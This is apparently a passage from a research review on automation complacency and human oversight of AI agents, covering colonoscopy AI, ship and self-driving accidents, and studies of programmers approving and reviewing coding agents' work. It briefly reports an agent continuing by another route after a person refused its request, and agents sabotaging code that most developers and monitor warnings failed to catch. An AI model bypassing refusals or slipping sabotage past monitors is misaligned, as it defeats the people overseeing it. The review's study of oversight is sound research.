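The groups differed in more than experience. Owners had chosen to buy cars with these features, and they had a year to forget about the cameras. Borrowers drove someone else's car, which was unfamiliar to them. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing owners' first month with the system to their twelfth, or by lending cars for a year.

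The drivers in the Federal Highway Administration's simulator looked through the windscreen *more* once they were used to cruise control, but they had no side task. The owners on real roads had phones, passengers and food to which they could turn their freed attention. The owners also had automatic steering, and drivers in the Leeds simulator watched DVDs far more with automatic steering than with cruise control alone.

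A driver who looks down at a phone in a car that steers itself stops checking whether the car is steering properly and stops watching for dangers it cannot detect. Only the second is a duty that remains from manual driving, and a camera pointed at the driver's face cannot distinguish between the two lapses.

### Colonoscopies without AI, after AI

In a *colonoscopy*, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the bowel and looks for growths while pulling it back out. Growths called *adenomas* can turn into cancer. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later or die of it. AI can now draw a box around suspected growths on the live video.

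Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors used to the AI's boxes examine patients without them. Zhou (2025) summarises the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021, then used it on some examination dates but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

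The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Doctors found adenomas in 145 of the 648 later patients, compared with about 184 if the old rate had held. The size of the fall is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous ones, stayed almost the same (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). Doctors found cancer in six patients before the change and eight after it.

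The slight differences between the two groups of patients don't obviously explain the fall. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the detection rate, because doctors find more adenomas in men. After adjusting for differences that affected detection, Budzyń and colleagues still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma.

Workload is a stronger objection. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. The extra work may have made doctors more tired or hurried, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the AI. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

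Zhou adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which would help show whether they found fewer adenomas because they hurried or because they searched less well. Zhou also finds it unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI were randomly assigned to that group. A comparison group of centres that never bought the AI would have helped rule out seasonal changes and trends over time. In a published reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

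Later studies have not found a lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

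| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found a significant change only for the less experienced doctors while they were using AI. They point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If AI changes how doctors search rather than what they are able to see, the effect might wear off once they stop using it entirely.

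But the Norwegian result does not rule out a decline among experienced doctors nearly as large as the one in Poland. The confidence interval for their odds of finding a growth after AI, compared with before, runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall in their detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%.

A longer Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues covered more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that the detection rate in procedures without AI did not decline, and that doctors who started with high rates improved. The study took place at a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI.

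### Skill, habit and the duties that AI leaves to the doctor

All three studies measured the automated task itself, with the machine taken away. In an unassisted colonoscopy, doctors search for adenomas, which the AI does on other days. A fall in detection would therefore be a loss of skill or a change of habit. It bears only indirectly on the duties that remain with the doctor. A doctor used to searching less might also overlook things that the AI never marks, as some participants in the CAD experiments did.

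In colonoscopy, the AI can mark only what appears on the video, so the doctor must still clean the bowel wall and steer the camera behind its folds. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that AI may free doctors to put less effort into watching each frame and more into exposing hidden areas and judging which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation", but offer it only as a possibility and do not report measurements. A researcher could test it by having someone who cannot see the AI's marks score how much of the bowel wall appears on each video.

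A letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests displacement instead. Doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in procedures without AI, and they found invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter proposes that the AI's boxes draw doctors' attention to tiny, mostly harmless growths and away from dangerous ones.

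Differences between the patients seem a more likely cause. The study was not randomised, and invasive cancers are often so large that a box elsewhere on the screen would be unlikely to make doctors miss half of them. Matching patients on recorded characteristics would not remove these differences if doctors left the AI off for patients they already suspected of having cancer. Randomised trials are better evidence, and they show the opposite result. In 22 studies that Zhou cites, doctors found advanced growths or cancers in 12.7% of patients when they used AI and 11.5% when they did not. So AI does not seem to make doctors overlook more serious growths on average, though they could still be missing more in parts of the bowel the camera barely reaches.

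### The Royal Majesty

Accident reports provide details that statistics lack. On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Nobody was hurt, and the accident cost about $7 million.

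The cable between the satellite navigation (GPS) receiver and its antenna separated 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda. The receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. According to the NTSB, the autopilot did not detect the change, so it no longer corrected for wind and current. Over the next day and a half, the ship drifted off course by about half a mile an hour.

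As a safeguard, the autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning. According to the NTSB, it should have sounded a loud alarm if that position differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, the two positions agreed even though both were wrong.

The officers had several ways to discover the error, and they belong to different categories of duty:

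- **Comparing the GPS with Loran-C.** The ship had a second receiver that used radio stations on land and did not depend on the broken cable. Checking one against the other is supervision of the machine, so this failure was automation complacency.
- **Identifying buoys and acting on what the lookouts saw.** Officers must do this however the ship navigates, so it was a remaining duty. One officer took a radar echo for the buoy he expected. The next did not see the following buoy but told the captain that he had. Lookouts reported unexpected lights and, shortly before the grounding, blue and white water ahead, and the officer did not change course.
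- **Setting the depth alarm.** Someone should have reset it from 0 to 3 metres on leaving Bermuda. It would then have sounded as the ship crossed shoals before the grounding, according to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*. This was a step in preparing a different machine.

The lookouts did their duty, but the officers failed to use the lookouts' reports. This failure looks more like the effect of expectation in Wickens's model than like displacement in the sense of having no attention to spare. An officer who is sure of the ship's position has little reason to expect shallow water and may explain away the signs of it. This interpretation is consistent with the NTSB's finding that the probable cause was over-reliance on the automated bridge system.

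The tanker Argo Merchant had grounded and broken up close to the Royal Majesty's route 19 years earlier, long before merchant ships could steer by GPS. So the Royal Majesty's grounding is not evidence that officers identify buoys less carefully with automated navigation than without it. The NTSB also linked the officers' performance to faults in the navigation equipment's design and to an inefficient layout of the displays on the bridge.

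### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and approached the site at 45 miles an hour with an operator in the driver's seat.

The software did not consistently classify the woman as a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that it identified a bicycle in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact. At 45 miles an hour, a car travels 24 metres in that time but needs about 29 metres to stop, even with hard braking. A person who takes 1.5 seconds to react would have to notice the danger about three seconds ahead, so one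 long glance away could make a crash unavoidable.

The operator had to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake, but also had to read system messages on a dashboard screen and tag events for engineers to study later. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one behind the wheel to watch the road and one to handle the system's data. It then removed the second person and left both jobs to the first. That added to the operator's work and took away a colleague who could have noticed that the operator was looking down.

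There is no good evidence that tagging events or reading messages drew the operator's eyes from the road that evening, in the way that manual tasks drew attention from monitoring in the laboratory experiments on complacency. The operator told investigators that they had been looking at the system's screen, but police concluded that the operator was watching a television programme on a phone, and the NTSB also attributed the inattention to the phone.

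Watching the road mainly meant supervising the machine. The software controlled the steering and speed and was supposed to detect obstacles, so failing to watch counts as complacency. The classification is less clear because the woman was away from a crosswalk, and the software's designers had not provided for detecting pedestrians there. To that extent the case resembles the unmarked tumour. The remaining duties were the jobs no machine did, reading messages and tagging events, and neglect of those did not cause the crash.

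According to Transport Topics, the NTSB listed causes besides the operator, including Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators and the pedestrian's crossing at night while probably impaired by drugs. Uber had also cut its staffing, so a rise in crashes afterwards could not have been attributed to the software alone.

### Why accidents cannot give a rate

A single accident can prove that a failure is possible. The Royal Majesty accident shows that two position estimates can agree because both rely on the same bad information, and that officers can disregard a correct warning from a lookout. Designers need to know about such failures even if they happen once in a million voyages. But one accident cannot show how often officers disregard lookouts, or whether automation makes them do so more often.

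Investigators start from a bad outcome and work backwards, so they rarely see neglect that had no consequences. Suppose officers with automated navigation skip a cross-check on 2,000 of every 10,000 voyages, and one in 1,000 of the voyages with a skipped check ends in a grounding. Investigators would examine two groundings and find a skipped check in both. If officers without automation skip the check on 4,000 of every 10,000 voyages, automation has halved the neglect, but investigators could not tell that from the two reports.

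Even a larger count of accidents doesn't give a rate without a record of the miles driven or voyages made. Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, most of them minor collisions in which the test car was hit from behind, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. That number could reflect poor supervision, bad software or a lot of driving. Even if the mileage were known, one death would be too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. When one event is observed, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number over the same distance is about 0.03 to 5.6, so the true rate could be as low as a fortieth of the observed rate or more than five times as high.

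Recordings of ordinary work can show how often people carry out a safety duty, which accident reports do not. The Virginia Tech cameras ran whether or not anything went wrong, so they could show how often drivers were distracted. Large passenger ships now carry recorders that store radar images and the voices on the bridge. A shipping company could pick voyages at random, count how often officers identified each buoy by sight or radar, and repeat the count on routes where the crew navigated by hand.

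## Studies of people who oversee AI agents

AI agents are too new for there to be decades of accident records. Most studies of the people who oversee them are surveys and short experiments from 2025 and 2026, and most of the participants are programmers.

A programmer gives a coding agent a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads files, writes code and runs tests. It sometimes stops to ask permission to run a command or change a file, and the programmer approves or refuses. The programmer then reviews the finished code and decides whether to accept it. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several agents at once, eight of whom usually ran three. The developers often started another agent to fill the time spent waiting for the first.

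The same programmer may also be on call for outages, answer security alerts or review colleagues' code. Someone at a clinic who oversees an agent that books appointments may still have to talk to patients. These tasks count as remaining duties if no agent performs them. Most of the research measures how well people supervise the agent itself, so it provides only indirect evidence about the remaining duties.

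### Silent defects and visible failures

For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its work without checking it carefully. Some had decided that a task wasn't worth the effort of checking. Others realized they hadn't checked carefully only when something went wrong, such as when an AI cited an article that did not exist. One scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked, much as drivers in the Leeds simulator watched DVDs once the car steered itself.

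In the experiment that followed, 36 people with at least basic programming skills each used an agent to write six short functions. The agent's code came in three kinds, and each person met each kind twice:

- **Correct work.** The code did what the task required.
- **A silent defect.** The code was wrong but passed the automatic checks.
- **A visible failure.** The code failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem.

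Participants had to get the checks to pass before they could finish a task. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures, as expected when a comment names the fault. They found and fixed the silent defects in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

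In 34 of the 43 tasks where people missed a defect (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence ratings, but only when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks.

Few of the misses came from doing nothing. The table follows the 71 tasks through the steps a person needed to take.

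| Step | Tasks that got this far |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked something related to the risks in the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The biggest drop came between the first two rows, when people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code failed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

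Eye-tracking glasses did not reliably show which participants were overseeing well. Across all the tasks, people who fixed the defect made fewer fixations a minute than people who missed it (147 against 167), but among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the difference was reversed. Heart and breathing measurements did not help either. Time was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair itself.

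A visible failure may have briefly made people more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This is weak evidence, because those 11 tasks came from six people.

The experiment measured oversight of the agent, not the overseer's other duties. Participants had one task at a time, with no alerts to answer and no patients to see. Nobody wrote the functions by hand, so the experiment also can't show whether people would have missed as many defects in their own code. It does suggest that careful supervision takes time. If a programmer needs five more minutes to catch a defect, they have to take those minutes from other work, and could easily take them from a security check that nobody is waiting for.

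### What programmers check in ordinary work

Scientists who write code seldom mention formal checks on what AI writes for them. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 of these scientists. Those who accepted more lines of generated code at once felt that AI made them more productive, as did those who made less use of practices such as testing and code review. People with fewer safeguards may get more real help, or they may just notice fewer of the mistakes. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and most respondents used a chatbot in a web browser, not an agent.

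The same survey asked respondents to describe one recent use of AI and how they judged the result. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 of these accounts. In 52.8% of them, the scientist reported running the code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned a review by another person. Scientists' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they described.

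Some scientists may have run tests without mentioning them. More importantly, many didn't test their code before they had AI. Without a comparison to work done without AI, the 3% figure cannot show that AI caused the neglect.

Professional developers may review an agent's code carefully but barely check the actions they approve. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. This matters for security because an agent can delete data or read a password file without leaving a trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than others, possibly because heavy users both hear about more incidents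 and face more approval requests.

The number of approval requests is part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and people's files, and lists weak user review as a factor in 105. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, which spared them hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to keep working. One person interviewed for that study refused several requests, but the agent kept going by another route.

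Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that an agent had sabotaged their code. Warnings from a monitor did not fully solve the problem, as 56% still accepted the malicious code when warned.

### Twice the output and the same number of reviewers' comments

Reviewing colleagues' code is closer to a duty that people still do by hand, because a programmer whose own code is written by an agent still has to read what everyone else's agents have written. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted *pull requests* (proposed changes to the code).

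He et al. found that developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. They compared the change in output among developers who started using AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. By their main estimate, a developer's own use of AI multiplied that developer's output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and the researchers could not tell how much of it came from AI.

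Human review did not keep up:

| Share of pull requests | Before the push | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

This looks like displacement, but the totals suggest a different cause. The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, and the number of reviewers 1.5 times. Applying the percentages in the table to the larger volume gives

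change in commented reviews per reviewer = 3.1 × (21 ÷ 39) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.1

Each reviewer wrote comments on about as many changes as before. He and colleagues likewise found that the median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers had twice as many changes to deal with and did the same amount of careful review.

A flaw in unread code can harm a customer whether reviewers lacked attention or time, but the cause matters to a manager deciding what to do, because training reviewers to be more attentive would not give them more hours. The company had also started using AI to review code, so part of the review duty was now automated too.

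He and colleagues looked for harm by tracking *reverts*, which are changes that undo an earlier change. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and that share did not rise when a developer started using AI. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

Revert rates are weaker evidence about safety, because a security hole can remain in a program for years without anyone undoing the change that created it. If people read less code, they may also notice fewer reasons to revert changes. He and colleagues acknowledge that counting reverts misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

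A falling share of failures can also hide a growing burden on whoever deals with them, because an on-call engineer's workload depends on the number of failures. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer had risen 40% while all pull requests had risen 80%, so reverts made up a smaller share of changes even though there were more of them.

### Fatigue among people who run several agents

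*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 1,488 workers at large US companies, conducted for Boston Consulting Group. It defines "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or monitoring AI too much. Of the respondents who used AI, 14% had experienced it, and people who oversaw several agents or used several tools were most at risk, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight put in 14% more mental effort and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload.

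Workers with brain fry also reported making 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones, according to iHeart's *Study Warns Overusing AI Can Give Workers 'Brain Fry'* (2026). The figures combine all of a worker's errors, so they don't show whether errors increased in duties that had nothing to do with AI, which would be the most relevant result here. Workers also counted their own errors, and an exhausted person may remember more mistakes. Companies may give the most tools to people whose jobs were already demanding, which would produce the same pattern even if AI didn't tire anyone.

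The survey also found that burnout was 15% lower among people who used AI to take over repetitive tasks, according to daily.dev's *'AI brain fry' affects employees managing too many agents*. People may therefore come to their remaining duties less tired if AI has taken over dull work, but more tired if they have had to watch it constantly.

The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed had trouble keeping track of their agents. They failed to notice when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and forgot which window belonged to which task. One said that running five or six agents left no idle time because one of them nearly always had a question. Young and Stanton's theory that people's capacity shrinks when they have too little to do seems a poor fit for that job, though it may apply to someone who watches a single slow agent.

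Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans the agents' work, records it and shows which agent needs attention. In a trial with 16 developers, people completed tasks 63% faster with the tool and switched contexts less. They also supervised one more agent on average at their busiest. They did not feel significantly more in control.

Better supervision tools may not free time for other duties. When the developers' work became easier, they took on more of it. They had little reason to do anything else, since the experiment gave them only coding tasks, but staff at a company that counts completed tasks would be in much the same position.

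Agents can also make several roles manageable for one person. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) is a case study of a developer who worked with four agents and covered four roles that a team would normally share. The results were consistent with the idea that agents can make up for the fatigue of switching between roles by taking over routine work, but the study covered only one developer.

### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

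Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An overseer has to follow the agent's plan, judge each step and foresee its consequences, all while using the agent to get work done.
2. The agent produces more than anyone can read and keeps asking for approval, so the overseer starts to approve without thinking.
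3. Because the agent does the underlying work, the overseer gets less practice at it and loses the skill and judgement needed to spot mistakes.
4. If developers then train agents on people's approvals, careless approvals reward plans that are easy to approve, which makes careful oversight harder still.

If this is right, the damage would extend beyond supervision to other duties. A programmer whose attention and judgement have worn down would probably check an agent's code badly and also respond badly to a security alert, while one who is careless only when checking the code may still respond well to the alert.

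Mitchell and colleagues present no new data. They draw on Bainbridge and on research about automation and AI, much of which concerns people who use AI for tasks such as writing essays rather than people who oversee agents. Their second step has the best support, since surveys and users' reports both describe people approving without reading closely.

Evidence for the third step is mixed. Once Polish doctors had got used to AI, they found fewer growths without it than they had before, but the Norwegian and Japanese studies found no lasting loss. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who often handed multi-step tasks to agents were about as good at catching silent defects as people who rarely did. The experiment had only 36 participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

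Participants in the same experiment also improved, fixing 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Between rounds, the researchers showed them how their solutions had done. Overseers in real jobs seldom learn so quickly what they missed, so the result does not refute the argument, but it suggests that lack of feedback is part of the problem and that overseeing need not make people worse.

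For the fourth step, Mitchell and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism but no measurements of overseers and agents getting worse together.

One view is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The counterargument is that a search engine only returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Wu and colleagues cite records of Claude Code, a coding agent, in which experienced users let the agent proceed without asking more often than beginners did, but also interrupted it more often. The experienced users could have become complacent, or they could have been learning where their attention is most useful.

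Another objection is that clearer explanations and better logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they point out that people rarely read explanations closely and that no display removes the fatigue of a long session. They answer the hope that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary by saying that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated and that laws require oversight now.

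Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning programmers to spend months either overseeing agents or writing code by hand, then giving both groups the same faulty code and the same unrelated safety duty. If the overseers did worse only on the faulty code, that would point to lost skill, but if they did worse on both tasks, that would support the stronger claim that overseeing agents reduces attention in general.

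### A watch on a submarine

In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose adding cybersecurity monitoring to the work of a submarine's fire control technician, who already tracks nearby vessels and plans the use of weapons. The technician would watch a display covering nearly a thousand connected devices and review the AI's reasons for each alert. A serious intrusion may appear in the same list as a notice about a printer's outdated software.

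The technician is busiest when the submarine is near the surface, surrounded by other vessels or manoeuvring a lot. Conklin and colleagues argue that an intrusion would also do the most damage then. They worry mainly that the technician will ignore the alerts, which would be a failure to supervise the AI. But reading an alert in a crowded strait takes attention away from the vessels outside, so the job could also produce displacement.

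They propose estimating the technician's workload from data the submarine already records, such as the number of nearby vessels, and holding back minor alerts when the workload is high. They have not tested this, and they call their central claim, that such data can predict when people review alerts badly, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result".

### One hour with three agents

An invented example shows how approval requests can crowd out a remaining duty. A programmer used to spend 45 minutes of each hour writing code and 15 minutes reading security alerts that no machine reads. Three agents now write the code. The programmer spends 15 minutes an hour setting tasks and reviewing results. Each approval request takes one minute to read, plus half a minute to get back to whatever the programmer was doing before. With N requests an hour,

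minutes left for the alerts = 60 − 15 − 1.5 × N

| Requests per hour | Minutes reading requests | Minutes lost to switching | Minutes left for the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| 24 | 24 | 12 | 9 |
| 30 | 30 | 15 | 0 |

At 10 requests an hour, the programmer has twice as long for the alerts as before, so relief is possible. The check just fits at 20 requests, or about seven from each agent, but not at more than that. A fourth agent making requests as often as the others would bring the total to about 27 and leave five minutes for the alerts.

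The programmer could keep checking the alerts by reading less of each request. At 15 seconds each, 40 requests an hour would still leave 15 minutes for the alerts. A manager who looked only at the alerts would see nothing wrong, even though the programmer was approving commands almost unread. If the programmer instead read every request and stopped checking the alerts, a study that measured only supervision would not detect the change.

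Interruptions make it harder to read the alerts in one sitting. If requests arrive at random, at an average of N an hour, the chance of 15 minutes without one is e^(−N/4), which is 8% at 10 requests an hour and under 1% at 20. The programmer therefore has to let the agents wait while reading. This is usually safe because a waiting agent does nothing, whereas a car on a motorway can't stop and wait for its driver to look up.

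Real overseers may have far less than a minute for each item. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. The experts had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or under 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

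### Why the agent may not cover the gap

If the overseer has no time for a duty, one might hope that the agent will at least mention a danger it comes across. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested whether AI models do this. Shin wrote 64 short descriptions of medical scans. Each contained a lung nodule and an unrelated serious finding, such as air trapped around a lung. When Shin asked for all important findings, the models reported the serious one almost every time. When Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they often left it out:

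| Model | Reported the serious finding when asked about the nodule |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

When told to report *only* the nodule, all four followed this bad instruction and left out the other finding every time. The results in the table are more worrying, because a busy person could easily make the request used there without meaning to exclude anything.

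More capable models did not always do better. On 24 of the scenarios, GPT-5 never mentioned the serious finding when Shin asked about the nodule, though only nine pairs of its answers were usable for that comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in most cases, and in 96% of them even when the instructions forbade it. A model's training may matter more than its size. In a test of 24 scenarios, a second model that checked for omissions found every missing finding.

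Shin wrote the test scenarios and used other AI models to judge most of the answers. The tested models gave single answers to short texts rather than working as agents for hours. Models released since then may behave differently. Still, the experiment shows that a model can do its assigned task well and stay silent about a danger it can recognise.

An agent's silence about dangers outside its task could also mislead the overseer. Suppose a person working alone would find half of those dangers, and the agent mentions 10% of them. If the person still finds half of the rest, the two together find 55%. But if the person assumes the agent's report is complete and finds only 20% of the rest, they find 28%, which is fewer than the person would find alone.

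### Which earlier findings carry over

None of these studies compared how well overseers performed an unrelated safety duty with and without agents. The older research on automation is still the best guide to that question, though it applies to some parts of the job better than others.

People supervise a machine less closely when other tasks keep them busy. This finding probably applies to people who oversee AI agents, since their day is full of other tasks. The findings on unmarked targets probably apply too. An approval request directs a person's attention, as a mark on an X-ray does, while a suspicious login that no agent is watching for resembles the nuclear device that soldiers in those studies missed while following an arrow to something else. The drop in detection may not be the same size, because it depended on how rare the target was and how the cue looked.

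Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also applies here. beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), a summary of the survey article, describes companies that reward employees for how much AI they use. A company that counts AI use or completed tasks but not how carefully people read alerts gives its staff a reason to start another agent.

People who oversee AI agents are less likely to get the relief that psychologists found in the laboratory because, unlike the participants, they can add agents until they are as busy as before. Relief is more plausible where an employer limits the number of agents or sets aside time for the safety duty still done by hand.

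Agents also differ from older machines in ways that could help. They can usually wait for an answer, and people can ask them to look for dangers outside their main task. A company could test whether overseeing agents harms its programmers' other safety duties by turning the agents off on randomly chosen days, planting a few harmless test alerts on days with and without agents, and counting how many the programmers notice.

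### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act regulates oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that grade students, screen job applicants or serve as safety components in critical infrastructure. Writing code does not by itself make an ordinary coding agent high-risk under the Act.

Article 14 applies to the companies that develop these systems. They must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

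- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene or stop the system safely

Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give those people the support they need. The organisations must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system works, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control them.

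Neither article limits how many systems one person may oversee or mentions the overseer's other duties. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, but Article 26 leaves employers free to organise their own staff. Mitchell and colleagues make the related criticism that oversight rules barely address whether a person can realistically meet these demands at every decision.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles would apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Employers can check which dates apply in the Act's current consolidated text.

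## Measures tried to protect the remaining duties

EU law leaves employers to decide how much time people who oversee AI get for their other duties. Employers have faced similar decisions with older machines. Hospitals have tried several ways to get staff to count patients' breaths.

### Making the breath count matter

An *early warning score* gives a patient points for each abnormal vital sign, and staff must call for help when the total gets too high. Staff can't work out the full total without a breathing rate, so a skipped count leaves an obvious gap.

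Recording rose sharply in hospitals that adopted these scores. In a 2008 audit that Garton cites, Smith, Fraser and colleagues found a rise from 26% to 73% at their hospital, which had introduced a score, taught staff about it and set up an *outreach team* of critical care specialists who help on ordinary wards. McBride, Knight and colleagues, in *Long-Term Effect of Introducing an Early Warning Score on Respiratory Rate Charting*, followed six wards that adopted a score and a new chart. This study appears to be the source of the 30% to 90% rise that Cretikos and colleagues mention. Odell, Rechner and colleagues (2007), in *The effect of a critical care outreach service*, surveyed 2,638 patients at two hospitals over five years.

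| Study | What the hospital introduced | Recorded before | Recorded after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Score, teaching and outreach team | 26% | 73% |
| McBride and colleagues | Score and new chart | 29.5% | 91.2% |
| Odell and colleagues | Score at both hospitals, outreach team at one | 6.0% | 77.9% |

Such large increases in several hospitals are unlikely to be a coincidence, but it is hard to tell which change caused them. In McBride and colleagues' study, recording had already reached 68.9% when all six wards had the new chart and only three had the score. Odell and colleagues found a larger increase at the hospital with the outreach team, but the two hospitals may have differed in other ways. *Increasing staff awareness of respiratory rate significance* (Butler-Williams, Cantrill and Maton, 2005) describes a hospital-wide teaching programme that followed poor audit results.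 Garton reports that recording rose by 54%, but the hospital had also introduced a score and an outreach team, so the effect of teaching alone is unclear.

All these figures count chart entries but don't measure whether the entries were right. Gonem and colleagues studied nurses in Nottingham who used such a score, which gave them a reason to fill in the box but also to avoid recording numbers that add points.

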